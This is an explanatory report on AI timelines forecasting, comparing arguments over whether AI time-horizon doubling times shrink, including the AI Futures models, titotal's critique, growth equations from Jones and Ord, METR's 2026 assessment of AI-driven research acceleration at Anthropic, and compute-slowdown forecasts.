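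This disagreement determines how much the ratio matters. Jurkovic's target is 9.9 doublings from 15 minutes, which takes 45 months with constant doubling times and 29 months with a ratio of 0.9. Lifland's target takes 73 months with constant doubling times and 37 months with the same ratio. Shrinking doubling times bring Jurkovic's date forward by 16 months and Lifland's by three years, before accounting for the rest of the model. In the full model, with all of Lifland's inputs at their medians, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if doubling times shrink and in September 2028 if they don't. The gap narrows to 20 months because the model also assumes that AI speeds up research in every scenario.

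For the same reason, the scenarios with "constant" doublings are not exponential in calendar time. titotal called the label misleading, and the forecasters added a note that the label applies before AI automates any research.

Lifland placed more weight on a second model, benchmarks-and-gaps, which gave him a median of December 2028. It estimates when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining difference between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's central estimates are 18 months for one of these differences, reaching a longer time horizon, and 24.5 months in total for the others. The ratio affects only the time-horizon estimate, so this model depends on it less than the first does.

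### titotal's objections and the replies

titotal published the critique of both models in June 2025 and objected to the time-horizon model's structure as well as its inputs. For titotal, the unexplained 10% was part of a wider problem: many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the forecast gave no reason to choose one with a constant ratio. The forecasters weren't consistent about the figure either, since a graph on the AI 2027 website had a caption saying that each doubling gets 15% easier.

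Lifland grants that his choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. He had picked a simple one without spending much time on comparisons. In the later reply, he says he wants a curve that reaches infinity at a finite level of effective compute, matches his intuitions about difficulty, and roughly fits both the past data and other trends. He tried several alternatives but found none that was comparably simple and suited his intuitions better. He kept the constant ratio and changed his central estimate from 0.9 to 0.92. He rejected 0.7, his own estimate for the longest tasks, because it fits the past poorly and looks too aggressive compared with other trends. The constant ratio is therefore a convenient approximation, and the evidence for any particular value is still mostly Lifland's intuition.

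The AI Futures Project responds to titotal's example of a 15-nanosecond starting horizon by arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, each horizon has its own doubling time, and a less capable system must have a longer one. Lowering the starting horizon should therefore move the whole curve to later dates.

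With the correction, the starting horizon matters a great deal. If the doubling time at 15 minutes is 4.5 months and each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the doubling time at 15 nanoseconds must be about 16 years, and getting from there to 15 minutes takes about 160 years. The reply answers the objection as long as the ratio depends on capability, but the forecast from a 15-minute start is still just as sensitive to the ratio.

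titotal's remaining complaint was that the arguments for shrinking doublings were thin, and here the forecasters gave the most ground. They had claimed in a footnote that the trend would look even more superexponential if it included the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which had been getting shorter. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 only one month after. titotal showed that this points the other way. If the older model was finished seven months before its release and the newer one a month before, the true interval between them is six months longer than the release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. The forecasters withdrew the claim.

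The forecasters had also cited the faster growth since 2024 as evidence. titotal answered that this could be a temporary boost or a new, faster exponential. The forecasters now agree that it isn't strong evidence and rely on the conceptual arguments instead. Kokotajlo leans towards attributing the faster growth to companies scaling up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, which they cannot keep expanding at the same rate. Other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including ones on which nobody expects doubling times to shrink.

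One of titotal's examples remains difficult for the forecasters. With their central inputs, the horizon rises from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI research. Computing power, data and staff would hardly change in that time, so titotal asks what would make the system so much more reliable on the longer tasks. If Lifland is right about long-horizon agency, a system that can manage a 1,000-year project has almost nothing left to learn for a 10,000-year one, and a small improvement could be enough. That explanation fails if each extension requires new training. But both forecasters' median requirements for a superhuman coder are far below these horizons, so rejecting the example would not by itself refute their dates.

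Despite these concessions, Lifland became more confident that doublings get easier. He now thinks he should have given it more than 45%.

### The revisions of 2025

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, largely in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. He made the 10% figure uncertain and allowed the shrinking to start later. In the new version, doubling times shrink from the start in 25% of simulations. In most of the others, they stay constant until some longer horizon, then shrink.

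titotal found the delayed start bizarre, because a forecaster who expects doublings to stay constant for now can no longer point to recent data as evidence of shrinking. Lifland replied that the conceptual argument is much stronger for long tasks. Going from 100 years to 1,000 seems to him much easier than going from one day to ten, whereas he is less sure that going from one week to ten is. The delayed start fits that reasoning better than a constant ratio from the beginning, but it also makes the assumption harder to check, since a run of constant doublings is compatible with shrinking later on.

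The May changes moved the median forecast of Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added 13 months on its own.

titotal then found a mistake in how the code handled AI's contribution to research. Lifland assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between the two, the multiplier should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. Correcting this added about nine months. By the AI Futures Project's count, all the fixes together moved the median to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

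Most of the 27-month delay therefore came from changes to how the model treats research, and only about six months from changes to the shrinkage. The shrinkage may still be important, because Lifland kept it in the model and changed only when it begins and how certain its size is.

titotal's broader view is that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong conceptual justification or validation against data. The forecasters answer that people cannot avoid such decisions. Someone who enrols in law school because the future is too uncertain to forecast is implicitly assuming that very capable AI is not close, and they think an explicit model, adjusted by judgement, is better than judgement alone. That is a fair defence of publishing a forecast, but it gives no extra support to any particular ratio.

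### From calendar time to effective compute

The AI Futures Model, released at the end of December 2025, replaced the April models. In it, the ratio explicitly applies to the amount of progress each doubling takes, not the number of months. If the first doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow by τ orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the next requires dτ, the one after that d²τ, and so on. The forecasters call d the doubling difficulty growth factor. Each doubling is easier than the last if d is below 1, equally hard if d is 1, and harder if d is above 1.

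To get back to calendar time, divide by the speed at which effective compute grows. If it grows by g orders of magnitude a year during one doubling and by g′ during the next, the two doublings take τ/g and dτ/g′ years. The ratio of doubling times is then

r = d × g/g′

With d at 0.92, each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before if effective compute grows at a steady rate. If that growth slows by 8% from one doubling to the next, the doubling time stays constant even though each doubling is easier. If it speeds up by 10%, r falls to 0.84. Doubling times alone therefore can't show whether doublings are getting easier, unless the growth of effective compute is also known.

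The model's main milestone is an automated coder, which could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. An automated coder is less demanding than a superhuman coder because it doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for it was late 2030. He moved his own median to mid-2032 to allow for errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

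With every input at Lifland's median, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the April model with shrinking doubling times. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of those years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. About one comes from slower growth in computing power and staff, and about one more from the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year comes from updated inputs, mostly those that govern how the time horizon grows. Despite the later date, the forecasters still assume that doublings get easier.

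Setting d to 1 removes the assumption that each doubling gets easier. In the earlier example of going from 15 minutes to ten work-years, the 16.3 doublings together need 9.3 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the first doubling if d is 0.92, and 16.3 times as many, or 75% more, if d is 1. The forecasters also expect the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, so the additional progress has to come in years when progress is slower.

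When Kokotajlo tried the neutral setting with his other inputs unchanged, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. A reader who set d to 1 on the model's website reported getting 2042, in a comment addressed to titotal. Other inputs probably explain most of the difference between 2034 and 2042. One is the horizon required for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo sets comparatively low because he considers a figure like 125 years far too high.

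Kokotajlo is not sure he should have left the other inputs unchanged. A natural reading of a time horizon is the task length beyond which a company is better off hiring a person. On that reading, constant doublings would never produce a system that beats people at every length, although he expects such a system to exist eventually. A forecaster who prefers constant doublings must therefore interpret the horizon differently, and may then need a different target. The neutral setting shows how much the forecast depends on the assumption, but it isn't a complete alternative forecast.

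*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) presents Thomas Kwa's alternative to the AI Futures Model. The AI Futures Model depends heavily on the doubling difficulty growth factor, and Kwa suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to pin that factor down. His model doesn't use time horizons and has eight parameters instead of 33. It assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, and that the share of AI research tasks AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, without ever reaching 100%.

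Kwa's median date for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research is in 2032, close to Lifland's date for the automated coder, though Kwa's milestone is broader. Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, and his model still has AI speeding up research, so the agreement is weak evidence for either date. But his model shows that a forecast for the early 2030s doesn't require assuming that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. That assumption matters much more for forecasts of 2027 or 2028.

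## The case that AI-assisted research shortens each doubling

Doubling times could shrink even if every doubling were equally hard, because AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. Long before any AI could test this idea, Solomonoff (1985) asked in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* what would happen once computer scientists were themselves programs running on the computers they were improving.

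### Researchers who run on their own inventions

Ord gives the simplest form of the argument. Suppose AI systems take over the job of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The ratio is 0.5, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

Solomonoff's own version includes a budget. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he expected this to become two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He wrote c for the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1:

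dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, spending at a rate R adds machines to the community, and the same money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the c² term, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time whenever spending is above zero. If a year's spending could buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, this takes about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5.

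The ratio is also higher than the 50% in the simple version. Machines already in use don't speed up when better ones appear, so near the end the community grows only as the square root of x, and each doubling of x takes about 71% as long as the one before.

Solomonoff guessed that by 2025 it would cost $100 million to build AI that matched the computer science community, and that spending $10 million a year from then on would make AI capability infinite in about 11 years, in 2036. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought capability was very likely to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He considered his critical assumption to be that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

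### When the feedback outweighs diminishing returns

Both versions assume that twice as much research effort always brings improvements twice as fast. Recent models of AI-driven research mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which is less generous:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as much. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A then takes 2^β times as long as the one before. Jones argued that growth had been steady because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had kept growing.

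AI could replace that population growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available for research. If AI does all the work, the labour it supplies is L = CA, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

As long as C stays constant, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The next doubling therefore takes

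r = 2^(β−λ)

times as long. Doublings shrink if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This is the power-law curve from earlier, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Some illustrative values show how much depends on the two numbers:

| λ | β | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
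| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.11 |

The third row leads to a singularity and the last row never does, although they differ only in β. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are far too rough and noisy to distinguish cases near the border between these outcomes.

While people still do much of the research, the ratio is higher than these values. If AI supplies a share s of the labour, doubling A raises total labour only in proportion to that share, and the ratio is roughly 2^(β−λs). In the third row of the table, with constant research staff and computing power, each doubling takes 1.27 times as long as the one before while people do all the research. The ratio falls to 1 when AI supplies 70% of the labour, and to 0.9 only when AI supplies all of it. AI companies have kept adding staff and computing power, which also shortens doublings. But computing power grows with calendar time,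 so it grows less during each doubling as doublings get shorter, and contributes less.

Research feedback therefore produces a constant ratio only if AI does almost all the research, computing power stays roughly constant, and λ and β do not change.

The equation also describes efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion because it gives more AI workers of the same ability. He regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more capable. To apply the equation to time horizons, a forecaster needs to know how many doublings of efficiency each doubling of the horizon requires. If each requires two, and each efficiency doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, then each horizon doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before.

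### Why the length of a cycle matters

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in cycles, because a new system can't help with research until somebody has built it. Ord asks what a singularity requires under these conditions. He writes T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the generation times of successive cycles, and proves that capability goes to infinity on a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

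- the generation times add up to a finite total
- capability grows without limit as the number of cycles increases.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If capability has an upper limit, no number of cycles will take it past that limit. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper limit, infinitely many cycles finish before a fixed date and carry capability past every finite level.

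Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. If generation times fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, like the doubling times in the earlier example, there is no singularity even if every cycle multiplies capability by a huge factor. If they fall slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, a singularity follows even if each cycle adds less capability than the one before, provided the additions have no finite total. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found a similar threshold for computers that design their successors. The cycles take infinitely long in total if the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, but if it is n² times as fast, they all finish in about 1.64 times the length of the first cycle.

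A doubling time can fall towards zero without producing a singularity. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time is six months in the first generation, then three months, six weeks and about three weeks. It halves once per generation rather than once per doubling, since the second generation contains two doublings and the third contains four. A forecaster who mistook the first three figures for the lengths of successive doublings would calculate a ratio of 0.5 and predict a singularity after a year. In this example, capability has grown about 33,000-fold after two years and is still finite.

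In Jones's equation, all growth faster than an exponential ends in a singularity. Ord concludes that when progress comes in cycles, growth is normally faster than an exponential but never reaches infinity, because each generation probably takes some minimum time. Designing the successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training of a model takes months. AI can take only seconds to rewrite the program that connects a model to its tools, but that is a small part of AI research. Ord expects the gains from it to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

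If each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

1. Exponential growth at the speed of human research.
2. Superexponential growth, as AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall.
3. Exponential growth at machine speed, once generation times have reached their floor.
4. A plateau, as capability approaches some upper limit.

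A constant ratio could hold only in the second phase. How long it could last follows from the earlier formula for adding up doublings. If doubling times fall from D to a floor of F, the fall takes (D − F)/(1 − r). With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a ratio of 0.9, different floors give:

| Shortest possible doubling time | How long the ratio holds | Growth in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 14-fold |
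| 1 month | 35 months | 20,000-fold |
| 1 week | 43 months | over 300 million-fold |

These are upper limits. Ord expects the growth rate to rise more slowly as it nears its maximum, so a clean superexponential curve would stop fitting before doubling times reach the floor. The third phase could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, a decade of progress at human speed would take a year.

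Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. Until they do, outsiders must look for the second phase in measurements of capability.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents.

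METR explains that a marked acceleration would have been surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on ever more computing power. The researchers measured the pace of progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

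The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

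METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. The staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and doesn't yet do research on its own. Those with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI makes them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal polls and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

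METR also lists reasons its estimate of the pace could be too high or too low. The index favours tasks that a program can check, and Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment, and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical impact grew.

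Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR gave it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access, and one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project.

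The estimate of the pace is therefore better supported than the explanation for it. Others can at least refit the published index scores, but the 80% is METR's judgement, based on documents that almost nobody else has seen.

### A jump, more computing power or feedback

The scores might reflect one unusually good family of models instead of a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models scored far above their predecessors in the spring of 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* suggests that such a jump could mislead because Anthropic may have used more training compute than its own trend implied, or may have tuned the models to its internal benchmarks. In the first case, progress would slow again as compute returned to trend. But the same analysis estimates that Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, roughly what the industry's long-run trend would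 predict.

A single jump in scores is easy to confuse with a steeper trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year, which implies that the earlier one was about 15. A single jump of 14 points on top of the earlier trend would have produced the same gain over the year. The two explanations can be distinguished by how models score after the jump, and most of that evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Including them raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. According to thezvi's blog post about the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could support a single jump, but the internal ones rule it out.

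A jump combined with a smaller acceleration remains possible. dprkay found that the data fit quite well if scores jump with Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. In that case, Anthropic's progress would still have accelerated, but by a good deal less than METR's headline figure.

Another explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. METR's confident statement about compute concerns the training of models, whereas Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks at the compute that researchers use to test ideas. He borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

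software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays constant, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and that counting this compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. METR was also right to be wary of the staff polls, because under the same formula a twelvefold rise in productivity, with compute unchanged, would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about twice what the index shows.

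The cause of the acceleration affects how long the ratio can hold. If better AI does the research that produces still better AI, the feedback can continue by itself. An acceleration that depends on more compute will last only as long as the budget keeps growing, because more compute requires more money.

OpenAI's own study, published in November with richer data than METR could release, also suggests caution. Mother Jones reports that, on a measure similar to METR's, the company's models were improving only slightly faster than before, even though many employees used AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace, OpenAI should have seen a similar speedup. The small increase fits better with METR's industry-wide figure of 1.4, and it makes causes specific to Anthropic more likely.

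### What one doubling of the pace implies

If METR's figure is right, and each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of index points, as Lifland expects, then effective compute doubles in 53% of the time it used to take. With a constant ratio of 0.9, the doubling time would take six steps to shrink that much. But it could also have dropped all at once and then stayed constant, or it could soon lengthen again. METR's figure compares the average slope in two periods, and testing whether the ratio is constant takes at least three.

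A forecaster could still assume that a constant ratio has applied since March 2024. On such a curve, the pace at any moment is inversely proportional to the time left until the singularity, whatever the ratio is, so the change of pace is enough to calculate a date:

| Increase in pace | Where the figure comes from | Date of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Top of METR's confidence interval | Early 2027 |
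| 1.9 | METR's central estimate | September 2027 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the confidence interval | Late 2028 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | Mid-2029 |
| 1.1 | Lowest figure from METR's alternative analyses | About 2039 |

The dates differ by 12 years, and all of them assume that the pace keeps rising. If it rose once and then stayed constant, which the data can't exclude, there is no such date. Ajeya Cotra states the same assumption in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where she writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

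The best argument that the speedup from AI-assisted research will compound is that METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Even without a bottleneck, doublings might not get shorter. In Jones's equation, when β is greater than λ, progress continues forever but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

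Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that is easier to meet than doubling times that shrink by a constant ratio. It applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing in early November, Anthropic said that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra, who reports the statement, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

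### How the AI 2027 forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project had already revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They had lowered their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

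By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) trusted time horizons less, though their forecast dates had hardly changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they call it a huge weakness of the method that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, and extend that trend until it reaches the uplift they expect from an automated coder.

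METR's assessment changed the dates far more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. Once it arrives, a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

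The largest reason was METR's estimate of how much AI contributes. If AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

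They then forecast the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) at a constant pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
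| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement counts for less because the methods share much of their evidence. Most draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures for automation or its staff's self-reports. The earliest date, February 2027, also comes from a model that had just failed a test. Filtering keeps only the few simulated futures in which AI had a 1.7-fold effect by November. This is the right correction if only the model's inputs were wrong, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining runs may also be wrong about the next few months. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required AI's effect to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later.

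The research-taste extrapolation is the strongest of the five methods for anyone who doubts that doublings will keep shrinking. It assumes that progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further, and still gives a date in 2027. Like Kwa's model, it shows that an early forecast doesn't require a ratio below 1. It does depend on the measured pace being real, and on a judgement about how much research taste a superhuman researcher needs.

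thezvi agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people shouldn't have needed METR to tell them, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 with its Opus 5.5 model six weeks earlier.

If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, AI sped up the pace by a factor of at most about 1.4, not 1.7. That would weaken the filtered model, which uses this number to select its runs. The constant-pace extrapolation would still hold, because it doesn't depend on what caused the recent pace, but only for as long as Anthropic can keep paying for the growth in computing power behind that pace.

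## The case that doublings stay constant or lengthen

Company budgets may affect the doubling time because they limit computing power. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons grew exponentially, and so did training compute, research staff and spending. If capability depends on these inputs, their steady growth explains the steady doubling time, and doublings will lengthen when that growth slows.

Training compute at the frontier grows about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and that growth will probably have to slow. Benjamin Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing usually falls around 30% a year, so fourfold growth requires about 2.8 times as much money each year. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it grew 2.8-fold annually, it would reach about $22 trillion after three years, most of the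 annual output of the United States.

The leading companies can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. But going from half of the chips to all of them would only double their compute, which equals six months of growth at the old rate.

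### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this argument into a model. They start by assuming that the time horizon H depends only on effective compute:

H = F(A × C)

C is the compute used to train a model, and A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply its effect. F can be any smooth function.

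They then need a rule for how algorithms improve. They use Jones's equation, but with the compute spent on experiments, E, in place of research labour:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Dividing by A gives the percentage rate at which algorithms improve, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, E. If E grows at a constant rate, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times that rate within months.

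Together, the two equations give

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, so C and E grow at the same rate, g. The growth of the horizon is then γ(1 + λ/β)g. Because the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and each doubling takes twice as long.

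A constant γ means that every doubling of the horizon requires the same multiplication of effective compute. In the AI Futures Model, this corresponds to a doubling difficulty growth factor of 1, the neutral setting that Kokotajlo tried. The two groups agree that effective compute drives the horizon but disagree about whether each doubling gets easier as the horizon grows.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the constant γ on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. On logarithmic scales, plots of horizon against compute were roughly straight lines with similar slopes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and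 doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute.

The lines level off slightly at the top, which would mean that doublings get harder. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, both for this reason and because it covers only two families.

That slope reproduces the past trend if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold. Effective compute then grows 14-fold a year and the horizon 3.3-fold, which is one doubling every seven months. This match is not independent support, because Whitfill and colleagues calculated the 3.5-fold figure from the horizon trend itself. The confidence interval for that figure runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

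The rule for algorithms is easier to dispute. In its favour, Epoch AI finds that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, so companies would not have seen those gains without more compute. But Epoch AI attributes the leap from GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to a new training method rather than much more training compute.

### What OpenAI's spending plans would mean

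Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at its past rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–30 pace. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

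Simple extrapolation gives a 50% time horizon of one month in 2029, but the slowdown delays it to 2033. The slowdown delays an 80% horizon of one month by seven years. It delays a 50% horizon of one week by only about two years, because more of the required growth happens before the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, that last delay grows from two years to seven.

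Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. It relies on one company's plans and on a seven-month doubling time that METR's newer measurements no longer support.

The example used earlier isolates the effect of the slowdown. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Suppose the growth of compute halves after 36 months, in March 2028. With constant doublings, eight have happened by then and the horizon is 64 hours. Each later doubling takes nine months:

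| Assumption | One work-month | Ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| r = 0.9 until compute growth halves in March 2028 | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| r = 1 | September 2028 | April 2031 |
| r = 1 until compute growth halves in March 2028 | March 2029 | June 2034 |

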